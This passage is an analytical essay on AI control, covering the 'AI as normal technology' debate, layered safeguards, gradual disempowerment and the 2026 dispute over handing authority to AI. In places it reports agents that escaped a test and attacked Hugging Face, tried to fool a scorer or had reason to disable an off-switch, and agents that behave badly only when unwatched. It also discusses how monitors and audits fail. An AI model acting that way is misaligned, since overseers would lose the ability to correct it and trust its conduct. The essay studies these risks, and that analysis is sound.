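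Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but that process took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are so dangerous.

Many agents are capable but not yet reliable. Suppose a pharmacist can choose between two AI agents for ordering stock, each right 95% of the time. One makes mistakes only with vaccines, so she can order those herself. The other makes mistakes at random, so she has to check every order. A later paper co-written by Narayanan and Kapoor proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy for this sort of reason (described in Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

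Slow adoption helps people control AI because it gives them time to notice and fix faults. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. That would give companies, professions and governments many chances to intervene, even if AI systems start improving themselves.

### Controls between reading everything and letting go

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the criticism of human review. If a person must approve every decision, they write, she tends to become a rubber stamp, or a less safe competitor wins. At the other extreme, a company could rely on an aligned model to make all the safety decisions itself. They see a limited role for both and recommend methods from computer security and safety engineering. The pharmacy could use several of these:

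- **Limited permissions:** the agent cannot open patient records, because it doesn't need them to order stock.
- **A circuit breaker:** ordering stops if a day's total exceeds three times the average.
- **A fail-safe:** when ordering stops, the pharmacy repeats last week's order.
- **Reversible actions:** wholesalers hold each order for two hours so that staff can cancel it.
- **Escalation:** the agent asks a pharmacist before ordering opioids.
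- **Audits:** once a month, someone compares the orders with the sales.

The pharmacist reads very few of the orders, but she can still get the outcome she intends without understanding how the model works.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do, much as many factory workers now monitor and program machines. They expect market forces to drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

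The prediction about jobs is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's weaker claims. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI could not also learn to manage other AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend using simpler, more reliable AI to oversee more capable AI. If that works well, the pharmacy may need few human controllers, and the prediction could be wrong even though control succeeds.

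### Resilience instead of a plan for superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the form of technological determinism that treats AI as an agent determining its own future. They argue that a technology's effects come from its interaction with people, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. They point out that the harm some people suffered from AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised by 2025.

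"AI as Normal Technology" argues against planning around superintelligence. It calls the concept, as people usually understand it, incoherent, because intelligence has no single scale and people can add AI's abilities to their own. It also argues that planning too far ahead is futile. Someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories, but not for computers.

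"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could settle the question. The paper's example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Better measurements later resolved the uncertainty. But the example also supports some preparation. If the measurements had taken ten years, a government would have had good reason to work on deflecting the asteroid in the meantime.

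The stronger argument in "AI as Normal Technology" is that a plan to guard against superintelligence could make other dangers worse. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power, and a flaw in one widely used model could affect everyone who relied on it. The paper favors resilience, society's capacity to deal with harm. For example, a model has no information about whether the convincing email it writes is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check for signs of fraud whoever wrote the message.

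Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open models and more competition would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course. That seems sensible for policies a government can reverse, but nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

The journalist Derek Thompson discussed Kapoor and Narayanan's view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, he accepts that AI will change employment slowly but thinks its emergent dangers, which even developers don't foresee, justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such action restricts companies before anyone has shown harm, and often bypasses normal lawmaking. They also concede that attackers don't have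 to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore does little to protect people from attackers, and the case for control has to depend on defences.

### Mueller on who decides what AI does

Milton Mueller defends human control on more philosophical grounds in an essay for the Internet Governance Project. The physicist Max Tegmark had asked what will happen once machines outsmart people at every task. Mueller answers that people, not AI, decide which tasks AI performs. He argues that machines have no values of their own, so they pursue only the purposes people give them. To act against those purposes, in his view, they would have to be alive, able to preserve and reproduce themselves independently of people.

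Mueller distinguishes three kinds of control. In the first, a person or machine adjusts its behaviour to serve a purpose, as a guided missile does when it homes in on a target its user has chosen. In the second, markets, laws and other institutions coordinate many people without any one of them being in direct control. In the third, when enough people dislike the results, they try to change them through public policy. Mueller thinks AI extends the first two kinds of control but leaves people responsible for all three.

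He is right about responsibility. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake, the people who built and deployed it cannot blame the machine. But people can be responsible for a result they cannot prevent, just as the owners of a dam may be to blame for a flood they can no longer stop.

Choosing a task also doesn't determine how a machine carries it out. When OpenAI chose the hacking test, nobody picked Hugging Face as a target. The coffee robot had a reason to disable its off-switch even though it wasn't alive.

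Another difficulty with his account of markets is that, if no individual controls what a market does, competition may do more than any deliberate decision to determine which tasks AI performs. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is more convincing because it depends on what a machine is permitted to do and on the institutions around it, rather than on the machine's nature.

### Slow firms and fast laboratories

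Recent figures on business use fit the prediction of slow adoption. The share of US firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to responses to a Census question cited in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026). At that rate, it would take nearly five more years for half of all firms to use AI.

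But the share of firms that use AI doesn't measure how much each firm uses it. A bakery that asks a chatbot for slogans counts the same as a bank that runs thousands of agents. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn against measures of adoption that ignore how heavily AI is used. Adoption could also speed up later, as the adoption of electricity did once owners had redesigned their factories.

Change has been much faster where people build AI. Anthropic (2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how much Claude decides what to build. Other work may not change as fast, because Anthropic's staff know the tools unusually well and programmers can often test code quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor still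 hold their view of software engineering. Their *At a glance* lists a June 2026 essay they wrote, titled *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*.

Both findings can be true, but together they weaken the argument from slow adoption. A laboratory runs its most advanced agents before any customer does, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. Slow adoption by ordinary firms gives their regulators time, but it gives much less time to a laboratory that uses one generation of AI to help build the next.

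### What Narayanan and Kapoor revised in September 2026

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, accepts part of this criticism. The two authors wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how uneven AI's progress would be, and therefore how quickly its hacking ability could improve.

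They still think that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. In their view, companies focused on alignment and neglected limits on what agents can access. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards that change how AI companies are run. They also say that controlling agents is not a solved problem, and that people will be able to control more capable agents only with enough investment in better methods.

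This is a significant change from 2025, when they thought control required no technical breakthrough. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since steady research may still fall short of a breakthrough. But the claim now depends on companies and governments doing something that the authors say OpenAI had failed to do.

AI as Normal Technology also says the incidents support its "continuity hypothesis". People discovered rogue agents that were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. One can object that agents that hid well would have gone unnoticed. Still, if ability grows gradually, agents that hide badly should appear before agents that hide well, and people now have an early warning. AI as Normal Technology treats it as an open question whether companies will change their behaviour in response.

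### Agents that take account of their overseers

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to weed out badly behaved systems before trusting them with anything important. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips quickly and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Critics reply that this screening may not work on a system that can tell when people are testing it.

Suppose the pharmacy's agent places a dangerous order one time in 100. In a trial of 300 orders, staff have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But if it places such orders only when nobody is checking, staff will see none even in a trial of 30,000. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already looking for ways to fool a scorer.

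Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals, and that better AI also helps people detect deception. But the oversight games with Guards and Houdinis suggest that extra ability helps the overseer much more in some tasks than in others, so detection may not keep pace with deception.

A better reply is that some controls don't depend on how the agent behaves when it is being watched. An agent with no way to reach patient records cannot leak them, however deceptive it is. The two-hour delay also works unless the agent can change the timer or deceive the staff. The objection is therefore much stronger against trials and audits than against limited permissions.

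Those limits still have to hold against an agent that looks for gaps in them. Several barriers are not much better than one if a single administrator's password opens them all. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the barriers on separate systems with separate passwords. This is ordinary security practice, but it takes time and money.

### Which controls survive competition

Companies may also drop controls that slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies have often competed by cutting safety, and that regulation ended this in meatpacking, mining and aviation. Once a company has to pay for the harm it causes, it no longer gains by being careless.

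"AI as Normal Technology" also cites self-driving cars. Waymo, which the paper describes as cautious, did well, while Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The paper attributes these business failures partly to safety failures. That is plausible, but the example covers only a few companies, in an industry where everyone can see a crash and usually tell whose car was involved.

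"AI as Normal Technology" itself gives social media as a counterexample to the case for ordinary controls. Companies competed to make feeds more compelling, and regulators acted slowly. Researchers still dispute how much harm this did. In some uses, AI will probably resemble cars, where ordinary controls have worked better. It will probably be more like social media in uses where mistakes are hard to see, such as ranking job applicants.

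Competition therefore tends to preserve controls that prevent a company's own losses. A pharmacy will keep the circuit breaker because it would have to pay for the excess stock. It has less reason to pay for a control that protects someone else, such as a company its agent might hack. Liability could give it that reason if a court can identify who is responsible and the company can afford the damages. Neither competition nor liability would help much after a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

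Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for a race between countries, because accidents mainly harm the country that allows them. They note that nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, didn't produce an arms race. But an AI agent that escapes from a test can attack a company on another continent, so the country that allowed the accident doesn't bear all the harm. Their analysis also excludes military AI, where the pressure to drop controls may be greatest.

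### How capable AI could become before the argument fails

According to theahura, the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually outperform people at everything. That overstates it, since a very capable system with few permissions might remain under control. But the human side of the partnership matters to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. If AI surpassed people at most work, as it has at chess, a person supervising it would add little and might be unable to tell a good reason for changing the controls from a bad one.

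"AI as Normal Technology" does not claim to predict what happens beyond the advanced but not superintelligent AI it describes. This is a reasonable limit on a forecast, but it means its argument cannot show that ordinary controls would work at every level of ability. Even Yampolskiy could accept much of the paper's account of the next decade and still think control will eventually fail.

There is already some evidence against their prediction about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, report that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This doesn't refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier experiment. A clearer test would be whether AI does much better than trained people at getting someone to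 hand over a password or sign a bad contract.

The case for ordinary controls would weaken most if a company applied the known methods properly and its agents still escaped. The Hugging Face attack was not such a case, because OpenAI did not use all the known methods. The argument would also weaken if hospitals, banks and power companies quickly gave agents wide powers with little supervision, and neither accidents nor regulators slowed them down.

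The opposing view is harder to refute because its defenders can always say that the dangerous system has not arrived yet. They could make it testable by predicting how often agents will escape. Suppose independent testers gave each new generation of agents a strong incentive to break out of well-built controls. If escapes per 10,000 attempts fell from 50 to 5 to 1 as the agents became more capable, the claim that more capable agents will escape control would look much weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to give up their claim that control can keep pace if escapes instead rose from 1 to 5 to 50 despite serious investment in better controls.

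## Authority given away: gradual disempowerment and the dispute over a handover

People could lose control to AI systems without any agent escaping, and counting escapes would not detect this. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as institutions come to need people less. A ministry might let AI systems draft its rules, and a bank might let them choose its investments, with every system doing what its owners asked. In a handover, people deliberately transfer decisions about society to AI systems, perhaps because they expect better decisions. In November 2026 leading figures at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic argued in public over whether people in the industry wanted a handover.

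### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that the institutions cannot run without people, and so must keep them fed, trained and more or less willing. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

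A coffee drinker gets her coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. Pay for labour has stayed near 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work more cheaply, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

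Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move to other work. The argument therefore depends on AI that can do that other work too. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2023) thought AI would need high intelligence, generality and autonomy together to do this, and that the systems of the time lacked at least one.

States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues attribute mass schooling and wider political rights partly to governments' need for educated workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator needs police, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. An armed drone would refuse only if somebody had designed it to, and the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse.

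Ideas and customs have also depended on people, because a creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep a harmful idea in circulation with fewer human believers. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. But Sydney did little harm and spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence for a culture that no longer depends on people.

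### A government that no longer lives on wages

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on company profits. It spends $4 billion a year on technical colleges, and closing them would eventually cut wages by a tenth. A finance minister who cared only about the budget would keep the colleges open, because closing them would save $4 billion a year but lose $8 billion in wage taxes.

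Then AI takes over most of the work. The government still raises $100 billion, but $90 billion now comes from the profits of companies that run AI systems and only $10 billion from wages. Closing the colleges would lose the government $1 billion and save it $4 billion, so the same minister would close them.

| | Wages bring in $80 billion | Wages bring in $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the yearly budget of closing the colleges | −$4 billion | +$3 billion |
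| Wage tax lost if all workers strike for a month | $6.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Profit tax lost if companies withhold it for a month | $1.7 billion | $7.5 billion |

Workers have lost most of their bargaining power over the treasury, and the companies have gained about as much, even though the minister has not become crueler and no AI system has disobeyed anyone. Voters could still insist on keeping the colleges, but they would now have to win that argument despite the budget, which used to support their case.

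Some states, which political scientists call rentier states, already live largely on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite research finding that people who pay little tax engage less in politics, while the government can use its income to keep elites and the army loyal. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and remains one. Institutions that are already strong can evidently survive a large income that doesn't come from wages. However, Norway still taxes wages and needs Norwegians as teachers, engineers and soldiers, so it has never been able to do without its people.

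### Losses that feed one another

The government in this example could tax the AI companies and pay every citizen an income. That would deal with poverty, but it would also make citizens depend on the government for their living while the government depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. People who have lost influence over the economy rely more on their influence over the state, but that influence is weakening for similar reasons.

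The same thing can happen with culture. If voters ask the state to protect them from AI propaganda, they give officials more say over what they read. If they strengthen democracy instead, the state becomes more exposed to any influence AI-made media has on voters. And companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades to protect their sales.

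Expectations can speed this up before the technology is ready. A student who thinks AI will read hospital scans in ten years may decide not to train as a radiologist. If many students decide this, hospitals will need the software even if it turns out worse than hoped. These students are adapting to a system that doesn't exist yet, which goes beyond the adaptation Winner described.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than before but have less say in decisions. If their income doubles while the economy grows twentyfold, their share of it falls to a tenth of what it was. The researchers compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose peoples have little power in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people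 struggle to get necessities. Those with a tenth of their former share might have to bid against data centres for land and electricity, and could have less of what they need most while entertainment became almost free.

Wages might rise in the early years of gradual disempowerment. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, they rise while AI takes over some tasks, because people become more productive at the rest, and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Rising wages would therefore not refute the argument or show that people are safe, but this also makes the argument hard to test in time. The paper suggests better measures than wages, including the share of output that AI produces, the amount AI systems spend without supervision and the fraction of major corporate decisions they mostly make.

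### Ownership, votes and loyal machines

People who do no paid work can still have a great deal of influence. Pensioners contribute little labour, but in many democracies governments are afraid to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote and own property. If everyone held shares in AI companies, perhaps everyone could live without working and still have the influence and legal means to protect their income.

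The comparison with pensioners is encouraging but incomplete. Pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and whom the state still needs, and they own things because courts and police enforce their property rights. Kulveit and colleagues accept that share ownership or a basic income might keep people prosperous, but they question whether the law would keep protecting people whose cooperation the state could do without, and nobody has good evidence on that either way.

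*Precedents for the Unprecedented* is more pessimistic about whether law will persist. It argues that a much smarter and better organised newcomer typically reshapes its surroundings to suit itself, so formal checks stop mattering. But its historical cases involve newcomers with aims of their own, so they bear more on the fear of a hostile superintelligence than on gradual disempowerment, which requires only obedient machines and ordinary incentives.

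Others doubt that people would lose influence against their will. One commenter on *Humanity vs AGI Will Never Look Like Humanity vs AGI* expects most people to tolerate a gradual loss of control because AI will bring them huge benefits, and thinks they can pass laws to slow it down if they want to. This is quite plausible for the first few steps. But it assumes voters will still have the power to slow things down by the time they want to, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that power to erode.

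A more promising answer is that AI could defend the people it serves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI systems stay under direct human control and owe their users duties like those of a lawyer or financial adviser. The systems would be loyal to their users, explain their actions and get informed consent for important decisions. They would also help users foresee where a decision might lead before consenting to it.

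Loyal advisers can still lead their clients to a result that every client dislikes. Imagine 1,000 firms of the same size. Each can save $20 million by replacing its workers, but this costs the firms as a group $30 million in sales, because the workers were also customers. The firm that automates bears only a thousandth of that loss, or $30,000. So every adviser truthfully recommends automating, and once all the firms have done it, each is $10 million worse off than before. Better forecasts would not change the advice, because each firm does better by automating no matter what the others do.

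The advisers could also work out a rule for all 1,000 firms and help their clients get it passed. Aligned AI might make such an agreement much easier to reach. But somebody has to ask for it, and a firm that expected to automate first and buy up its rivals would not. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. The example of the 1,000 firms suggests they are right on the second point.

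*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, points out that they also assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving when it could do half of today's jobs, employers would still need people for the other half, and much of the old dependence on people would remain. People could still lose influence in the occupations that AI had taken over.

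### A chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

Kulveit and colleagues describe society as a whole, while *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) is about whoever builds or owns a superintelligence and expects to command it. Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, argues that such a system would absorb its owner's power, whereas an ordinary tool adds to it.

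He illustrates this with a chief executive whose agents work at fifty times human speed. A one-hour meeting lasts fifty hours for them, which is longer than a normal working week. While she sleeps for eight hours, they do 400 hours of work.

Suppose the agents bring her one question for every hour they work, or 1,200 questions a day. If she spends eight hours a day on them and gives each ten minutes, she settles 48, or 4%, and the rest pile up. So the agents ask to settle anything worth less than $1 million themselves. She agrees, because otherwise the company would stall. A few weeks later they ask her to raise the limit, for the same good reason. No agent has disobeyed her, and she has approved each change. Clark (2025), a cofounder of Anthropic, retells the analogy in *Import AI 435* and writes that the company develops well-meaning ways to "route around" her. Clark found this quite persuasive.

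Aguirre sets five requirements for meaningful human control. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The chief executive in this example still formally has some of these abilities. She can override any decision she hears about, but she no longer hears about most of them, and she understands less of the company each month.

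She could slow the company down. Agents run at fifty times human speed only if somebody pays for the computers and lets them run. The same remedy was available for Wiener's worry about fast machines. But for every hour the agents wait for her, the company loses fifty hours of work, and a rival whose agents don't wait would pull ahead. Waiting would hurt the company much less if every company had to do it.

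People also control organisations they do not follow in detail. Shareholders may meet for only a few hours a year and understand little of what the company does, but they often get the profits they wanted because they can rely on auditors, courts and the threat of dismissal. An owner who is slower than their AI agents might likewise rely on AI auditors that work as fast as the agents, provided the auditors don't share the agents' faults or side with them. Such control can work without the full comprehension that Aguirre demands, but it is much less reliable.

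Aguirre argues that even perfect alignment would not remove the problem, because the differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control "either impossible or meaningless". "Meaningless" seems too strong if the executive gets the company she wants and can still change her mind. The word fits better if she can no longer tell whether this is the company she wanted, because all she knows about it comes from the agents' summaries.

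His conclusion is also more conditional than the claim that superintelligence is uncontrollable by nature. He allows that controlled superintelligence might be technically possible, through formally verified systems that gain ability gradually, but thinks it would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities. Much of his case is therefore about control failing under competition. If he is right, the first company or country to build a superintelligence would not keep its power for long. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Newsletter November 2025* (2025) presents this as a correction to the belief that the winner of the race would gain unprecedented power and wealth. The winner might still grow very rich before then, which may be enough to keep people racing.

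### What Axios reported and what Amodei denied

In November 2026, AI company executives joined what had been a discussion among researchers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit that gradually handing society's future to AI was a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* adds that he wanted companies to guard against accidental as well as intentional transfers of control, and to take account of competitive pressure. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued on X that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

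Three days later Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes the report's opening, which describes the view that humanity "should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI systems". It also quotes a passage about a several-year-old Anthropic slide, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to Yeni Şafak, Axios attributed the view to some employees associated with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who reportedly think that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this, saying that Amodei has consistently supported human oversight and that the company trains Claude to preserve it.

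Amodei answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit printed in full. He said it was absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes faster or better decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he would not trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and he thinks the same argument applies to government by AI.

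He then separated this question from the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. His view of that automation is mixed, because it can save lives but also eliminate jobs, and he said people may want limits on using AI to build the next generation of AI. He also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic.

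Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report. The report and the denial can both be true, because Amodei spoke for himself and Axios described what some of his employees think. They also concern somewhat different claims, since a person could want superintelligent systems to make some decisions that people now make and still reject government by AI. Someone could also expect people to hand over authority and dread the result. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, called the idea an "extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", but added that not everyone who holds it thinks it is good.

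None of this shows how common the view is inside Anthropic. The sources were anonymous, and the rivals who objected to the view compete with the company, which had made its stock market debut a week earlier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, an AFP report, notes that Amodei did not address two of his earlier remarks. In February he had told the *New York Times* that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give orders to people. The first remark may have been about tasks, such as reading a heart monitor, and the second was a prediction. Both are compatible with his post, but they help explain why people doubted it.

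Altman made a similar remark in a Forbes interview in February. *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that he ultimately wanted to hand over the leadership of OpenAI to an AI system. He reasoned that if the goal is to build AI that can run companies, his own company should be the first to accept it. He can reconcile this with his November speech only if running a company counts as a task. But whoever runs OpenAI decides what its most capable models may do and who may use them, and those decisions affect many people who have no vote in the company.

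### Whether people should keep control

The simplest argument for a handover is that AI may make better decisions. Suppose a region's officials decide 1,000 times a year whether to evacuate a town before a flood, and are wrong 100 times. If an AI system would be wrong 20 times, keeping the officials in charge means 80 more errors a year, some of them fatal, and anyone who insists on human control should justify those errors to the people in those towns.

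Flood decisions have a clear aim, though, and hindsight usually shows who was right. Most political questions are different. Past cases can't show the correct trade-off between the incomes of the young and the pensions of the old, because people disagree about what a good result would be. An AI system could work out the consequences of each option better than any minister. But to call one option best, it would need to weigh some people's interests against others', and somebody has to choose the weights.

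A second argument is that people in control are dangerous. They start wars and may order an obedient machine to do terrible things. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues that people are not safe to themselves or others, so leaving them in control may produce unsafe actions, but that giving the decisions to AI leaves them dominated and subject to its whims. He concludes that the control problem has no desirable solution. That follows only if either people or AI must have all the control. A constitution can limit a dangerous president without replacing her, by letting her command the army but not dissolve the courts, and AI systems could face similar limits.

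The third argument is about speed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will accelerate change so much that the world will have to settle major questions far faster than human institutions were designed to, with little time for long deliberation or trial and error. If a parliament needs two years to pass a law and the problem changes every month, its laws will always be out of date. People might then want AI to decide for them, but they might also want AI to help the parliament work faster, or want the change to slow down. The argument from speed doesn't favour a handover over either alternative.

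Amodei's objection from legitimacy applies even if AI governs well. A ruler who decides well still wrongs people if they never agreed to the arrangement and cannot end it. If 60% of a country's voters chose to let an AI system set taxes, the vote would give the system some legitimacy, as democratic approval does for an independent central bank. The arrangement would be much harder to defend if later voters could not undo it, since they would live under a government they had never chosen.

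Obsolete turns the same principle against Amodei. It argues that a legitimate democratic process would start by asking whether to build such a transformative technology at all, and Anthropic has gone ahead without a vote. This doesn't weaken his argument against government by AI, but it suggests that he hasn't applied the principle to the earlier decision to build the technology.

Self-determination is a separate value that can matter even when everybody is comfortable. Elon Musk has long predicted that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", and Altman replied in November that he did not want to be one. A well-kept Labrador has food, company and medical care, but its owner decides where it lives. The essay *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* argues, from its author's high regard for individual and group autonomy, that even aligned superintelligent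 agents would probably bring a kind of existential catastrophe. This will not persuade someone who cares mainly about health and comfort, and no experiment could settle the disagreement.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises a further difficulty with machines that rule in people's interests. He imagines that ants had been able to align humans with ants' interests, and finds no completely satisfactory way they could have done it. An ant might ask for sugar and a dry nest, but it could not ask for anything ants have no concept of, or judge whether a human who offered such a thing was helping. People might be in this position with a superintelligence. If so, a machine that sincerely promised to serve human interests would still have to decide much of what those interests are.

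The argument about taking authority back is the most practical of these, and even someone who doesn't particularly value self-government has reason to accept it. Suppose a handover has a 95% chance of making a society better off by 10 units a year, and a 5% chance of making it worse off by 200 units a year. Over a century, the expected result is a gain of 940 units if people can undo a bad handover after one year, but a loss of 50 units if they can never undo it, even though the machines are equally good in both cases.

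Supporters of a handover can reply that human rule also risks irreversible harm, such as nuclear war. If that risk were large enough, even a permanent handover could be the better gamble. Nobody can reliably estimate the risks of either option, which is a reason to prefer steps that people can reverse.

### Where a task becomes government

Amodei's distinction works well for single decisions, since letting a car choose its route is clearly different from letting an AI system choose the government. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, disempowerment would happen through the tasks people delegate to AI.

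Imagine a city that uses AI to write letters to residents. The letters improve, so the city lets the system sort benefit claims, then forecast spending, then draft the budget. At first 30 officials check the draft. After some years of good budgets, only two do. The council now receives 600 pages each spring and votes on them in an evening. It has handed over only tasks and still has all its legal powers, but if it rejected the budget, nobody at city hall could write another one.

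The system might also summarise 100,000 comments from residents before the vote. Amodei recommends this sort of use, in which AI brings together citizens' opinions and helps them find common ground while people make the decisions. It could make the council better informed than any before it, but the council would learn what residents wanted, and then what they could afford, from the same system or one like it.

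The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a time when the systems that control the world are "way beyond our understanding". The council is close to that point with its budget, though no machine has taken power from it.

The line between task and government is therefore not a safeguard, because a long enough series of tasks can cross it without anyone deciding to. It still helps explain what is wrong with the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a better test. It argues that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The council has kept its decision rights only on paper and has no other way of getting the work done. Institutions that can revise the arrangement are of little use until it has one again.

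By this test, a hospital that lets AI read every scan has not given up authority if it keeps enough radiologists to resume reading scans without it. A city could pass by keeping ten budget officials instead of two and having them write a rival budget every other year. Altman's AI chief executive might pass if a human board could dismiss it and someone else could take over immediately.

Amodei seems to accept part of this. He counts building AI as a task, but he also wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Building those models could change who governs. Yet Anthropic stated in its stock market filing, The Straits Times reports, that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September and that each version speeds up work on the next. Amodei did not say where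 the limit should be. A company in a race will find it hard to set one alone, for the same reason that a city under pressure to cut taxes will struggle to keep eight officials it hopes never to need.

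## The calls to ban or slow superintelligence: control over what gets built

A limit that would put any one AI company at too great a disadvantage might be workable if every company had to accept it. Since 2025 several campaigns have called for such limits on AI development, and some want an outright ban. Refusing to build a machine is a form of control that works even if nobody could control the machine afterwards, provided everyone able to build it refuses. The proofs that no procedure can sort all programs into harmful and harmless don't rule this out, because people don't need to know what a program would do to decide against writing it.

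### A ban, or a slower pace

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They would lift the ban only once there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence safely and controllably. They put the burden of proof on the builders without claiming that control is impossible, and they don't say who would measure the consensus or enforce the ban.

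Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come much closer to calling control impossible, at least with present methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot choose what the systems end up wanting. They expect that such a superintelligence would pursue its own aims and kill everyone, whoever built it. They therefore want a worldwide treaty that outlaws research into more efficient methods and puts advanced chips under international monitoring, which could apply to as few as eight of the best chips of 2024. States would have to be willing to enforce the treaty by attacking data centres in countries that refused.

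People inside the industry have asked for less. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees have power that outside campaigners lack, because their companies need them, at least until AI can do their work. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) linked to the letter and used its phrase for his own plan. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but he says pacing does not mean halting training.

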